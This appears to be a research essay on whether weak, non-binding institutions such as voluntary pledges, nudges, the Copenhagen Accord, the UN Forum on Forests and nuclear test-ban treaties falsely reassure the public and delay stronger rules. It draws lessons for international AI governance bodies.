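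A Swiss experiment also suggests a small effect. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, surveyed 2,112 people of voting age about plastic waste from shops and emissions from imported cars. Some read about the industry's voluntary efforts, which for plastics included a promise to cut packaging by an amount equal to almost 5 per cent of Swiss households' plastic waste. Compared with people who read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure, their support for regulation was 0.13 points lower for plastics and 0.14 points higher for cars on a seven-point scale, and neither difference was statistically significant. Each difference is about two points on a 100-point scale, and the margins of error rule out a fall of more than about 7 points in either case.

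The Swiss texts described action across an industry, so a lack of breadth can't explain the result. But people who read them rated the industry's measures no more effective than the neutral group did. They seem not to have believed the companies' account, and if it didn't reassure them, they had no reason to drop their demands.

Weak measures therefore probably lower the general public's support for strong ones by a few points at most. Kim and colleagues recruited participants to represent the US population, so their results don't overturn the earlier findings on activists and officials. These groups are much smaller than the public, but they do most of the work of getting a law passed.

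### A test with real money and a real vote

In most surveys, supporting a law costs nothing. The University of St.Gallen's *Does green investing reduce political support for green policy?* (2026) describes a Swiss experiment in which participants could spend money to support or oppose a climate law. In 2023, about a month before a referendum on the law, researchers asked citizens to divide 1,000 francs between two real investment funds. Some participants learned that one of the funds was climate-friendly, while the rest saw only standard financial information. Everyone then read arguments from both referendum campaigns and could donate part of their payout to either side.

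*Green Investing and Political Behavior* (Kölbel, Ramelli and colleagues, 2026) found that offering people a green fund did not reduce their support for the law, as measured by donations to the campaign for it and voting intentions. A repeat of the experiment in Britain gave similar results, and the combined data from both countries showed a small rise in support.

An earlier version of the paper, *Is sustainable finance a dangerous placebo?* (2023), added that the 2,051 Swiss participants seemed to overestimate what the fund achieved, which makes the study an unusually direct test of the critics' argument. The participants still continued to support the stronger measure.

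However, people choose to invest in a fund themselves, and doing so may remind them that they care about the climate. Nobody takes part in a UN scientific panel in that way. A referendum also puts the strong measure to a vote on a set date, so people can easily see that the fund doesn't replace it, whereas AI rules rarely come before voters so clearly.

### The Paris Agreement and the size of a pledge

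The closest test of an international commitment concerns the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, under which each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. In *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2019) surveyed 2,230 American adults in late 2018, after President Trump had announced that the United States would leave. Some respondents read a scenario in which the government joined in 2021 and pledged to cut emissions by 25 per cent within ten years. Others read one in which it refused to join.

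Respondents then compared three policies, two at a time. The first would cut emissions by 25 per cent and add $32 a month to the average household's energy costs. The second would cut them by 10 per cent and add $10 a month, and the third was to do nothing. The pledge raised the share who preferred the 25 per cent cut to doing nothing from 64 to 78 per cent. Among Republicans, the share rose from 46 to 66 per cent.

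In a second experiment, with 1,574 people, Tingley and Tomz varied the price of the 25 per cent cut. Support fell as the price rose, but the pledge still added 14 or 15 points at every price, up to $128 a month. A third experiment, with 1,248 people, varied the pledge itself. The table combines its results with those of the first experiment.

| US pledge | Prefer 25% cut to no action | Prefer 25% cut to 10% cut | Prefer 10% cut to no action |
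|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 74% |
| 10% | 76% | 28% | 84% |
| 25% | 78% | 65% | 75% |
| 30% | 69% | 57% | 71% |

Both sides of the AI dispute can find support in the second row. A low pledge raised support for the ambitious policy by 12 points when the alternative was to do nothing, but lowered it by 8 points when the alternative was a modest policy that would also meet the pledge. Tingley and Tomz think people use the pledge as a reference point, so once a government has promised a 10 per cent cut, they see a cut of that size as sufficient and inaction as a broken promise.

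So the effect of a weak commitment depends on the options being considered. An earlier promise to take some action might help the case for compulsory inspection of AI developers if a parliament's only alternative is no law. If the alternative is a duty to publish an annual report, the same promise could make the report seem like enough.

The low pledge did less damage than the 8-point fall suggests, because the ambitious policy had no majority to lose. Even without any pledge, only 36 per cent preferred the 25 per cent cut to the 10 per cent cut. The government gave up more support by not making a higher pledge. Promising 25 per cent raised support for the 25 per cent cut to 65 per cent, and even an excessive promise of 30 per cent raised it to 57 per cent.

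The 8-point figure is also less certain than the 14-point one because it compares people from two separate surveys. If half of the third survey's respondents read about the low pledge, the 8-point figure's margin of error is roughly 5 points either way.

Two features of the design probably made the pledge look more powerful than it would be in practice. First, the survey spelled out which policies would "honor" or "violate" the pledge, a connection voters would normally have to make themselves. Second, the comparison group read that the government had openly refused to join, which may itself lower support for action by suggesting that the government thinks the problem is unimportant or the remedy too expensive.

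Other evidence suggests that merely mentioning an international commitment has little effect on people's opinions. In 2019, when about 4,000 people in Switzerland read about their country's emissions target, presenting it as an international obligation improved their opinion of it only very slightly.

The results apply better to some AI bodies than to others. A summit declaration in which governments make specific promises resembles a Paris pledge, and could likewise lead people to judge laws against too low a standard. A scientific panel makes no promises on anyone's behalf, so it gives people no target against which to judge a law, and neither the helpful effect nor the harmful one applies to it directly.

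### Telling people how little a measure does

If people drop their support for a strong measure because they overrate a weak one, correcting them should restore that support. Experiments have tested this with nudges, which steer people without forcing them, for example by signing households up for green electricity unless they opt out. In each experiment, American respondents decided whether to introduce a carbon tax, usually while imagining themselves as policymakers.

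In the first experiment, 70 per cent of participants would introduce the carbon tax when it was the only policy available. Support fell to 55 per cent when they could also introduce the green electricity nudge, even though they were free to choose both. In later experiments, support fell by 8 to 19 points. A nudge that encouraged saving for retirement left support for the tax unchanged at 44 per cent, so people were treating the green nudge as a partial substitute for the tax, rather than simply being reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

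Professional training did little to stop the nudge from lowering support for the carbon tax. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked on policy, 76 per cent backed the tax when it came first in the survey, compared with 59 per cent when the nudge came first. The officials studied by Malhotra and colleagues also became less keen on strict rules. Together, the two results weaken the argument that people who understand policy are unlikely to be reassured by weak measures.

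Respondents generally rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, though it would cut emissions far less. In the last experiment, some of them also read that the nudge's total effect would be small and that most emissions came from other sources. Among people who considered the nudge first, 60 per cent of those without this information then backed the tax. The share was 72 per cent among those who read it, about the same as the 70 per cent among people who considered the tax first. The information removed the drop in support for the tax, and support for the nudge itself hardly changed (82 per cent without the information and 79 per cent with it).

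False beliefs explained only part of the effect. Even respondents who knew the tax would work better were less willing to introduce it once the nudge was available. Support for the tax also recovered to 73 per cent when respondents read that its revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes. It seems that people wanted to avoid an expensive policy and the nudge gave them a respectable way to do so. A minister who can point to an AI summit is in a similar position, and may know how little the summit did.

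Other attempts at disclosure have had less effect. Tingley and Tomz told a random share of respondents that the Paris Agreement was voluntary, and it made no difference. Kolcava showed some participants a magazine-style article that accused the companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating their environmental record. Participants who read it rated the companies' measures 0.68 points lower on the seven-point scale, a large change for a short text, but their support for regulation barely changed.

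The correction could restore support for the tax because the nudge had lowered it, whereas in Switzerland the companies' claims hadn't lowered support for regulation. Demand for rules on disposable plastic was already high, at 5.1 out of 7 in the neutral group, which left less room for it to rise. The article on plastics also made people feel more strongly that consumers were responsible for the problem, which may have drawn some of their attention away from legislation. Respondents on the political right, who were less supportive of regulation to begin with, did become somewhat more favourable.

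These results suggest how an AI body might limit any false reassurance. Stating that it has no legal powers may not help, since a similar sentence about the Paris Agreement had no effect. The correction that worked told people how much of the problem would remain. An AI testing institute could do the same by listing the leading models it hasn't examined and the dangers its tests don't cover. The nudge results suggest that this wouldn't reduce support for the institute much.

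### The missing experiment on AI

No experiment yet seems to have tested whether telling people about company safety commitments, a national testing institute or an international AI body changes their support for binding rules, though one may exist outside the preprint literature. The closest studies address parts of the question.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. On average they preferred safety to innovation as the aim of regulation, government authority to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones.

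Whether a proposal put safety first changed its chance of selection by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either of the other two preferences. Whether governments or companies ran it changed that chance by only about 3 points, and respondents in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation. On average, people rated even the less popular designs above the midpoint of the scale. A public that cares so much more about a scheme's aim than about who runs it might well accept a voluntary one with "safety" in its title. But Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to compare proposals, and didn't test whether learning that one scheme already exists makes people want another less.

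Respondents in China preferred national regulation to international regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. A fall in demand for international rules would therefore start from a lower level in these two countries, whose agreement a treaty would need.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) did vary whether safeguards existed, but it concerned the possible suffering of AI systems. It asked people to imagine working at a technology company and coming to believe that its most advanced model had subjective experience. Some read that the company had safeguards against painful experiences, some read that it had none, and some read nothing about safeguards. Among the public, 34 per cent of those who read nothing about safeguards chose one of the two answers at one end of a scale from support to opposition, compared with 30 per cent of those who read that safeguards existed and 60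 per cent of those who read that there were none.

Learning that there were no safeguards had a large effect on respondents, while learning that safeguards existed had very little. People may already assume that safeguards are in place. If they assume the same about AI regulation, announcing a new body won't reassure them much more, and critics would do better to publicise the absence of rules than to attack the body.

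Trust could raise or lower support for regulation, depending on what people trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted the government were more likely to support both softer and stronger AI regulation, while high trust in AI itself may go with less support for intervention. A testing institute could increase demand for rules if it made people trust the government more, but might reduce it if it mainly persuaded them that the models were safe. These findings are correlations, and they don't show which kind of trust an institute would build.

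The experiment would be easy to run but would need a fairly large sample. One group would read about the UN panel or NAAIMES, another would read the same text with a list of what the body leaves undone, and a third would read about an unrelated international body. Kim and colleagues' 3-point change was about a seventh of a standard deviation, which implies a standard deviation of about 21 points. With that spread, researchers would need about 770 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point fall.

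### What a survey leaves out

Respondents in these experiments answered minutes after reading about the weak measure. The effect might fade within a week, or it might build up if people hear every year that leaders have met to discuss AI but never hear what the leaders failed to agree on. Measuring this would require surveying the same people over months or years.

Everyone in an experiment's treated group has also just read about the measure, whereas most real AI bodies are not that widely known. If a body lowers support for stronger action by 10 points among people who know about it, and a fifth of voters know about it, support among all voters falls by only 2 points. If the true effect among those who know about it is closer to 2 points, support among all voters falls by less than half a point.

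The method is also unfair to defenders of modest bodies, because researchers usually explain the problem to everyone before they mention the weak measure to some. All of Tingley and Tomz's respondents read about the worldwide goal of fighting climate change, and all of Kolcava's read about plastic waste or car emissions. This makes the groups comparable, but it means the experiments can't measure any benefit a body brings by drawing attention to a danger. For someone who first heard of catastrophic AI risk because of a summit, that benefit could be larger than any false reassurance.

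Effects on organised campaigning are even harder to measure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their experiments whether voluntary efforts help companies lobby regulators directly, or persuade campaigners to target companies instead of laws. Kolcava concludes that petitions and campaigns are a more promising check on companies than short-run shifts in public opinion. If a modest AI body led a few large donors to switch to another cause, the campaign for binding rules could collapse without any change in the polls.

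The officials Malhotra and colleagues surveyed at least had some influence over regulation, but they answered without having to placate an industry or negotiate with a rival government. A negotiator who favours a weak body because it will keep a strong one off the agenda is unlikely to admit this in a survey.

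## Forest and climate negotiations observed from inside

*Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020) draws on the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov's participation in 21 negotiating rounds over ten years, and on interviews with 44 diplomats and policymakers from 24 countries. Dimitrov worked as a colleague of the negotiators, who may tell colleagues things they would never admit in a survey.

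This access matters because most of the bargaining happens in private. In an interview for The Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021), Dimitrov said that campaigners can attend the opening and closing sessions of a UN conference, but not many of the working groups or private talks between delegations. Independent reporters have more access, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 31 January* (2000), on the forest talks described below, omits countries' names when it covers informal meetings.

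The text of an agreement doesn't reliably show why governments made it weak. Thompson (2010) argued in *Rational design in motion* that researchers should also study the bargaining, because different motives can produce the same design. Governments may want loose rules because they don't know what they can deliver, or because strict rules would be expensive for them. Thompson found that uncertainty explained the flexible parts of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change quite well, but that governments later loosened the rules mainly for selfish reasons.

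Dimitrov's theory adds another motive, the wish to appear active. Dimitrov thinks that an empty institution, whose mandate excludes policy, serves its founders in two ways. It hides the failure of negotiations, because the public sees something that resembles a result and is falsely reassured. It also pre-empts policy, because governments can answer any new demand by saying that a body already exists.

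Dimitrov joined the European Union's climate delegation in 2009, when the EU was pressing for a strong treaty, so he was not a neutral observer. Independent records are a useful check on his account.

### A forum instead of a forest treaty

Governments failed throughout the 1990s to agree on a forest treaty. A temporary UN panel met from 1995 to 1997 and produced about 140 proposals for action, but could not agree on whether to begin treaty negotiations. Its successor, the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests, took up the same question and had until early 2000 to answer it.

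Canada and the EU led the governments that wanted a forest treaty, while the United States and Brazil led those that opposed one. Dimitrov told The Ecopolitics Podcast that, as time was running out, the American delegation proposed a permanent organisation for non-binding discussions about forests. It made the proposal in a speech about the value of forests and America's commitment to protecting them. Negotiators then went through the mandate of the new UN Forum on Forests word by word and made sure that it could not make forest policy, carry it out, or fund anyone else's.

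Governments later used that mandate to rule policy proposals out of order. This is the best evidence of pre-emption in the case because it concerns what governments did with the Forum rather than what the public thought of it. Opponents could probably have blocked the proposals anyway, since UN environmental talks usually require consensus. But the mandate let them do so on a point of procedure, without having to argue against protecting forests.

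Dimitrov recalled that every other government initially opposed the American idea. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded a more mixed reaction at the final session, in February 2000. Australia also proposed a permanent, non-binding arrangement. India wanted a permanent forum and no treaty, Brazil wanted a permanent mechanism under the General Assembly, and the main bloc of developing countries supported a permanent dialogue. Some of these governments hoped for a better-funded body than the one they got, but the United States was not imposing a forum that no one else wanted.

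Supporters of a treaty saw the danger. Some refused to accept any mention of a new forum unless the text also mentioned a treaty, and several said that a forum would not bring action. The two sides reached a deal just before six in the morning on 12 February, after hours of private talks. Within five years, governments would "consider with a view to recommending the parameters of a mandate" for a legal framework on forests. The wording was obscure enough that both sides felt they had won. Canada had wanted treaty negotiations and did not get them, but its delegate said he was proud of achieving what Canada had wanted for so long.

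The promise produced no agreement. At the Forum's second session, delegates could not agree on instructions for an expert group on the legal framework, according to IISD, which publishes *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*. They sent the next session a draft entirely in brackets, which mark text that governments have not accepted. The Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–27 May 2005* (2005) records that the five-year review ended without a negotiated outcome or even a ministerial statement. The forest review gave opponents another opportunity to refuse, whereas defenders of the UN's AI bodies hope that the review in 2027 or 2028 will add powers.

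The Forum's mandate is fuller than Dimitrov's description suggests. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Report on the 4th session of the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests* (2000), the resolution that founded the Forum, lists generating financial resources and providing a place to develop policy among the Forum's functions. It also provides for a "compact" secretariat and invites voluntary contributions, so governments had promised the Forum very little money for these tasks.

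UN Web TV's *United Nations Forum on Forests (UNFF)* lists the Forum's main achievements as a forest instrument in 2007, a network to help countries find finance in 2015, and a strategic plan with six goals in 2017. None of these is binding, and more than 25 years of meetings have not led to a global forest treaty. The Forum could be called weak, or empty if voluntary goals don't count as policy.

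Dimitrov's study also covers the UN Commission on Sustainable Development, which governments created to follow up on the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. The forest talks took place under its authority, and its weakness affected them. In 1997 it could not advance the forest panel's recommendations, so a special session of the General Assembly had to decide the next step. One delegate in 2000 doubted that a sub-agency of the Commission could ever challenge institutions such as the World Bank on the economic causes of deforestation. Governments replaced the Commission with another forum in 2013.

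### Whether a forest treaty was within reach

The forest records show that some governments meant to deflect pressure for a treaty. But the Forum could have delayed a treaty only if one was possible, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin gives several reasons to doubt this. Some developing countries would not consider a treaty without new money. Rich countries had little to offer, and one said it could obtain funds only once a legal agreement existed. Costa Rica believed that a treaty was necessary in the long run, but acknowledged that political support for one was lacking and suggested a transitional arrangement instead.

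Campaigners were also divided over a treaty. Some environmental groups feared that it would legitimise bad forestry, and indigenous peoples feared that it would further restrict their rights to live in and off forests. If campaigners had united behind a treaty, there would have been much more pressure for the Forum to relieve.

The break-even calculation implies that a body can do little harm by closing policy windows that governments were unlikely to use. The forest case seems to fit, though the evidence is not conclusive. When the temporary panel ended in 1997 without agreement on a treaty, the disagreement was public, and governments simply set up another temporary forum. A critic could answer that the second forum absorbed the pressure that the first one's failure would otherwise have created. To settle the question, we would need a case in which negotiations failed and governments set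 up no new body.

Dimitrov (2005), in *Hostage to Norms*, offered a partial explanation for the Forum that doesn't assume anyone planned to mislead. Governments had come to accept a norm that they should cooperate on environmental problems, and this discouraged them from walking away from failed talks. A powerless body let them stay involved. Dimitrov also argued that governments sometimes design "decoy" institutions to prevent effective ones. Some delegates may have wanted a decoy while others wanted to avoid ending the talks with nothing.

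The article also suggests that hollow institutions make people more sceptical of global governance. Such scepticism is nearly the opposite of reassurance, but it could also delay action. People who have watched several UN bodies achieve little might still want rules but stop expecting them from international negotiations. They might then turn to national law or give up.

Dimitrov's claim about the public rests mostly on logic. The argument is that if talks ended with no agreement at all, voters and campaigners would notice and keep pushing. Neither negotiating records nor interviews with diplomats can show whether the Forum stopped them. Down To Earth (2000), an Indian environmental magazine, reported in March 2000 that governments had agreed to set up a permanent UN body to protect forests, which sounds reassuring, but it also reported that the meeting had fallen short of the full treaty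 talks Canada wanted. Readers of that report had the information they needed to avoid false reassurance, and most other people probably never heard of the Forum.

### The Copenhagen Accord

The climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009 had a much larger audience. About 115 world leaders attended, and more than 40,000 people applied for accreditation. The conference was supposed to complete two years of negotiations on what should follow the Kyoto Protocol's first round of emission targets.

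Dimitrov found that governments had already decided in November, at a preparatory session in Barcelona, to seek a non-binding text. One delegate made the critics' case before that decision had produced any results, arguing that an open failure would be better because it would raise the pressure on governments. The Accord itself can't have caused Copenhagen's failure to produce a binding treaty, since governments had given up on one a month earlier.

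Governments did not entirely hide that they had lowered their aims. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), Australia, speaking for a group of mostly rich countries outside the EU, told the opening session that the aim was a political vision that would lead to a binding treaty as soon as possible. The EU said a binding agreement could come at a specified time in 2010. Anyone following the talks closely could tell that aims had dropped, but most of the public was not following closely.

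On the last evening of the Copenhagen conference, a group of about 30 countries agreed on the Copenhagen Accord, bypassing the texts that two official working groups had spent two years preparing. The Accord listed countries' own promises on emissions, with no penalties for breaking them. It also included a 2°C limit on warming and a promise of $100 billion a year for developing countries. News of the Accord got out before the full conference had considered it, and most reports said leaders had managed to "seal the deal". Dimitrov thinks its name alone was grand enough to persuade a concerned citizen that governments had something in place.

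The final session began at three in the morning and lasted nearly 13 hours. By Dimitrov's count, six states blocked the Accord's adoption. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded protests from Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan. Several objected to the secretive process, and Tuvalu and Sudan also objected to the contents. The conference eventually agreed only to "take note" of the Accord, which therefore had even less legal standing than its drafters had intended.

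Governments that wanted much stronger action disagreed about whether to accept the Copenhagen Accord. Tuvalu and the Maldives are both low-lying island states that could lose much of their land to the sea. Tuvalu rejected the Accord and described the money on offer as a reward for betraying its people. The Maldives had reservations about the 2°C limit but supported the Accord as a basis for negotiating a legally binding agreement, which it hoped to reach by 2010. Because the two countries had similar interests, their disagreement was largely about whether a weak agreement helps or hinders a strong one.

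Some governments may have wanted the Accord to hide their failure, but any false reassurance it gave probably lasted only days or weeks. Khor (2009), in *Copenhagen ends by only "noting" an Accord after much wrangling*, acknowledged that early media coverage was ambiguous after the first statements from the American president and the British prime minister. But Khor, writing for an advocacy group the day after the conference closed, said it had ended "in disarray". Most delegates left disappointed. When Sabel and Victor (2016) reviewed climate diplomacy in *Making the Paris Process More Effective*, they treated Copenhagen as the most striking example of its faults.

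Many people soon saw the Copenhagen conference as a failure, which makes it a partial test of the delegate's prediction. Any pressure that followed did not produce the binding treaty that the Maldives wanted by 2010. The next major agreement came in 2015, and its targets were less binding than Kyoto's.

### From the 1992 convention to Paris

Defenders of modest bodies can find support in the same negotiations. The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change set a general aim of avoiding dangerous interference with the climate but no binding limits on emissions. It also created regular conferences and a permanent secretariat, which governments used to negotiate everything else in the table.

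| Year | Agreement | What governments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Framework convention | A shared aim, reporting and regular conferences |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | Binding cuts for industrialised countries, averaging 5.2% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012 |
| 2009 | Copenhagen Accord | Voluntary promises, a 2°C limit and a finance goal, which the conference only noted |
| 2010 | Cancún Agreements | Formal decisions that took up the 2°C limit, the finance goal and countries' promises |
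| 2015 | Paris Agreement | A duty on every country to set its own target and revise it upwards every five years |

The step from the 1992 climate convention to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol is a clear example of escalation. Governments used the existing framework to agree on binding emissions limits at only the third conference under the convention. However, the limits applied only to industrialised countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

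The Cancún decisions complicate Dimitrov's account of Copenhagen. They adopted the main elements of the Copenhagen Accord, and Dimitrov called them very substantive in the same interview in which he called the Accord an empty institution. Governments may have written the Accord as cover, but others could still use the text a year later, so the intentions behind it in December 2009 were a poor guide to its effects.

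According to Sabel and Victor, countries began making their own pledges to fill the gap left by the Copenhagen climate summit. They welcomed this approach because governments that don't know what they can achieve may reject a binding target but agree to try something and report the result. But in February 2016 they warned that the Paris Agreement could have little real impact unless governments built a serious system for reviewing one another's pledges.

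Paris is broader than Kyoto because it requires something of every country, but it does not bind any of them to a particular cut. Whether it was an escalation depends on whether breadth or binding cuts matter more. Dimitrov, who took part in the negotiations, said that Paris was "not clearly an empty institution". Many governments had seriously wanted strong policy, and the EU had fought for the duty to revise targets upwards. Dimitrov nevertheless thought that countries such as Saudi Arabia or Russia could use the agreement as an excuse for weak policies at home. The agreement might then increase action in one country and reduce it in another, which would be hard to see in global totals.

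The convention's founders left its voting rules unsettled, and governments have never agreed on any, so decisions need consensus. This has slowed every later step. In 2009 Papua New Guinea proposed making decisions by a two-thirds majority, but the proposal failed for lack of consensus. Requiring consensus also lets a single government block a decision. Dimitrov saw this happen in 2007, at a meeting to approve a report by the UN's climate science panel. Saudi Arabia objected to a world map of future water supplies, other delegations argued about it for a day and a half, and the map never appeared.

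In practice, consensus sometimes doesn't require every government to agree. When Bolivia objected at Cancún, the other governments went ahead without it, but they could hardly have done so if the United States or China had objected. An AI body that can decide by vote, as WAICO's Council can, has an advantage, at least on paper, though members that lose an important vote might leave.

Governments also dealt with forests outside the Forum on Forests. On 18 December 2009, while leaders were arguing about the Accord, the Copenhagen conference formally adopted a decision on deforestation, asking developing countries to identify what was driving forest loss and to set up national monitoring systems. The decision was far from a binding forest treaty, but the Forum's existence had not prevented it. The UN's AI bodies would likewise find it hard to block rules by themselves, because national parliaments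 and smaller groups of countries can act without them.

### How critics and defenders read the emissions record

In its Emissions Gap Report of November 2025, the UN Environment Programme estimated that global greenhouse gas emissions reached 57.7 billion tonnes in 2024, 2.3 per cent more than in 2023. It projected warming of about 2.8°C this century under the policies then in place, compared with projections of 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement.

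Critics point out that emissions are still rising more than thirty years after the convention. An essay in the Cairo Review (2023) described the annual climate conferences as empty institutions that had failed to prevent dangerous warming while the UN issued celebratory press releases. The essay uses the term for any agreement without substantial binding commitments, a much broader definition than Dimitrov's, which covers only bodies that are empty by design. Almost every international AI body is empty by the essay's definition, but a critic using Dimitrov's would need evidence of what the body's founders intended.

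In a *Nature* comment, *Environmental treaties are paralysed*, Kim and Bridgewater (2025) also argued that existing institutions do too little. They wrote after negotiations on a plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025 without a draft text. They described "institutional paralysis", in which organisations hold meetings and issue plans but cannot achieve their purpose. Even if governments kept all their current climate pledges, warming would reach dangerous levels. The first global review under the Paris Agreement found that the world was off course, and little action followed.

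Kim and Bridgewater's explanation is mostly that climate change has outgrown the powers governments gave its institutions in 1992, most environmental bodies are short of money, and consensus lets reluctant countries water down every decision. None of this involves deception by the founders. But they do think institutions now make symbolic gestures to preserve the appearance of progress, because admitting failure is politically risky. A body founded in good faith could therefore become a source of false reassurance decades later. Kim and Bridgewater also think public confidence in the climate convention is eroding, so the gestures may not be persuading many people.

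Defenders emphasise the fall in projected warming. They can argue that regular conferences kept climate policy on governments' agendas, and that the cycle of pledges gave campaigners a standard to hold ministers to. Tingley and Tomz found that an international pledge can raise public support for cutting emissions, which suggests one way this might work. However, solar panels and batteries became far cheaper over the same period, and governments would have used more of them even without a treaty. We therefore can't infer from the fall in projections how much the agreements contributed, or from rising emissions that they made matters worse.

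The type of problem also affects how quickly a weak agreement can lead to a strong one. Dimitrov attributes the success of the ozone treaties partly to the small number of industries that caused the damage, whereas almost everything people do contributes to climate change. Regulating the training of the most capable AI models is closer to the ozone case, since only a few companies train them. Regulating every use of AI would be more like climate policy, so slow progress on emissions is a better warning about that task than about limits on a few developers.

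Kim and Bridgewater propose an independent expert body to recommend which environmental institutions governments should reform, merge or close. Governments would have to explain how they would carry out each recommendation or why they rejected it. A similar rule for AI could require governments to close a forum unless an outside review found that it was achieving something, which would make it harder to use the forum as a permanent excuse for delaying stronger action. But governments might close a forum during a quiet period and then have nothing to build on after an accident.

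The plastics talks may eventually provide the comparison the forest case lacks. Governments failed openly in Geneva in August 2025, without creating a new forum or a grandly named accord. If the delegate who preferred open failure at Copenhagen was right, pressure for a plastics treaty should grow faster than pressure for a forest treaty did after 2000.

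## Arms control agreements and public pressure

Nuclear arms control has a longer record than the plastics or forest talks. The United States and the Soviet Union signed at least ten agreements between 1959 and 1979, and Americans with opposing views complained that these agreements lulled the public and the government into being less vigilant.

The critics disagreed about what people should be vigilant against. Hawks thought a treaty would weaken the country's will to match Soviet forces, while disarmament advocates thought a partial treaty would weaken the demand to get rid of the weapons. Miller (1984) reported in *Politics over Promise* that, after more than a decade of talks on long-range missiles and bombers, many liberals believed the talks had legitimised the arms race and many conservatives believed they had hidden a Soviet build-up.

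The disarmament advocates' version of the false-reassurance argument is closer to the dispute over AI bodies, because they wanted stronger action and feared that a modest step would forestall it. But the hawks' version is easier to check, because weapons tests and warheads are better documented than public pressure.

### The hawks' version

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground. Several witnesses told the Senate that the treaty would make Americans complacent. *Lulling and Stifling* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, collects their testimony. Lewis Strauss, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that pacts labelled "peace" often turned out to be first steps towards disaster. General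 Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Chiefs' most serious reservations were about "a euphoria in the West which will eventually reduce our vigilance".

The Chiefs therefore recommended safeguards, and the Senate insisted on them. The safeguards included a vigorous programme of underground testing and, by Krepon's count, led to more than 700 tests. They were adopted out of fear that the military would be lulled, before anyone could see whether that would happen.

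Sean Lynn-Jones wrote a chapter on "lulling and stimulating effects" in *Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass, 1987). An agreement has a stimulating effect when it leads a government to spend more on weapons, perhaps because the armed forces ask for new ones in return for their support. The book tested common claims about arms control against the histories of particular agreements. On whether agreements had lulled the United States into spending less on defence, the journal *Foreign Affairs* summed up the book's evidence as "quite the contrary".

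The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the book, so a sceptic might want other evidence. Miller's figures support the same conclusion. Between 1971 and 1980, the decade of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the number of deployed American warheads doubled and the number of Soviet ones tripled. The United States also developed a new missile, submarine, bomber and cruise missile. We can't tell from case histories what it would have built without the agreements, and it might have built even more. But this buildup is hard to reconcile with the claim that the treaties made the Pentagon complacent.

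Hawks still make the argument in other forms. *Overselling and Underperforming* (Trachtenberg, 2021) argues that the United States cut its arsenal under the treaties and then often failed to modernise what was left. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) holds that officials who want to protect the negotiating process are slow to act when the other side cheats. This second claim concerns a few hundred officials rather than the public, and evidence from defence budgets can't refute it.

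Disarmament advocates could accept nearly all the evidence against the hawks, because their complaint was that the treaties came with more tests and more warheads. Lynn-Jones's finding therefore makes their version of the lulling claim more plausible, though it doesn't show that the treaties quietened the public.

### The campaign against fallout

The movement for a test ban grew out of fear of radioactive fallout. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how an American test series in 1954 spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen 85 miles from the site. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. In 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, began to appear in wheat and milk.

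The most important American group was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which launched in 1957 with a large newspaper advertisement. A later advertisement showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a small girl, with the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried". In 1960 thousands of people attended a SANE rally in New York, and 5,000 of them marched to the United Nations. The following year Women Strike for Peace organised demonstrations by 50,000 women in 60 cities.

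The United States and the Soviet Union voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, and by late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted the pause to continue. It ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing.

Fallout may have mattered less to public opinion than the campaigners thought. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, reviewed 42 national polls and found that Americans strongly supported a negotiated test ban with the Soviet Union but strongly opposed stopping their own tests unilaterally. Only one survey, taken during the pause in testing, found a majority against American tests in the atmosphere. By 1961 most people wanted to resume testing, even before the Soviet Union did.

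Graham concluded that campaigners had misjudged the public. Their focus on fallout and the voluntary pause obscured the broad support for a two-sided ban, and President Kennedy learned of that support only after deciding to seek a limited treaty. If Graham is right, the campaign helped put nuclear testing on the agenda but also made a partial ban more likely than a full one.

### Testing and protest after 1963

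The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September 1963 by a wide margin. Even I. F. Stone, a left-wing journalist whom Boyer calls sceptical, wrote that peace had broken out. Both governments moved their tests underground and carried on. The usual yearly counts give these approximate totals:

| Country | Tests in 1959–63 | Tests in 1964–68 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 150 | 230 |
| Soviet Union | 140 | 75 |

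Boyer points out that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, some with weapons fifty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The comparison is a little unfair, because the earlier period includes almost three years in which neither side tested. Soviet testing fell at first, but nearly 500 of the Soviet Union's 715 tests came after 1963.

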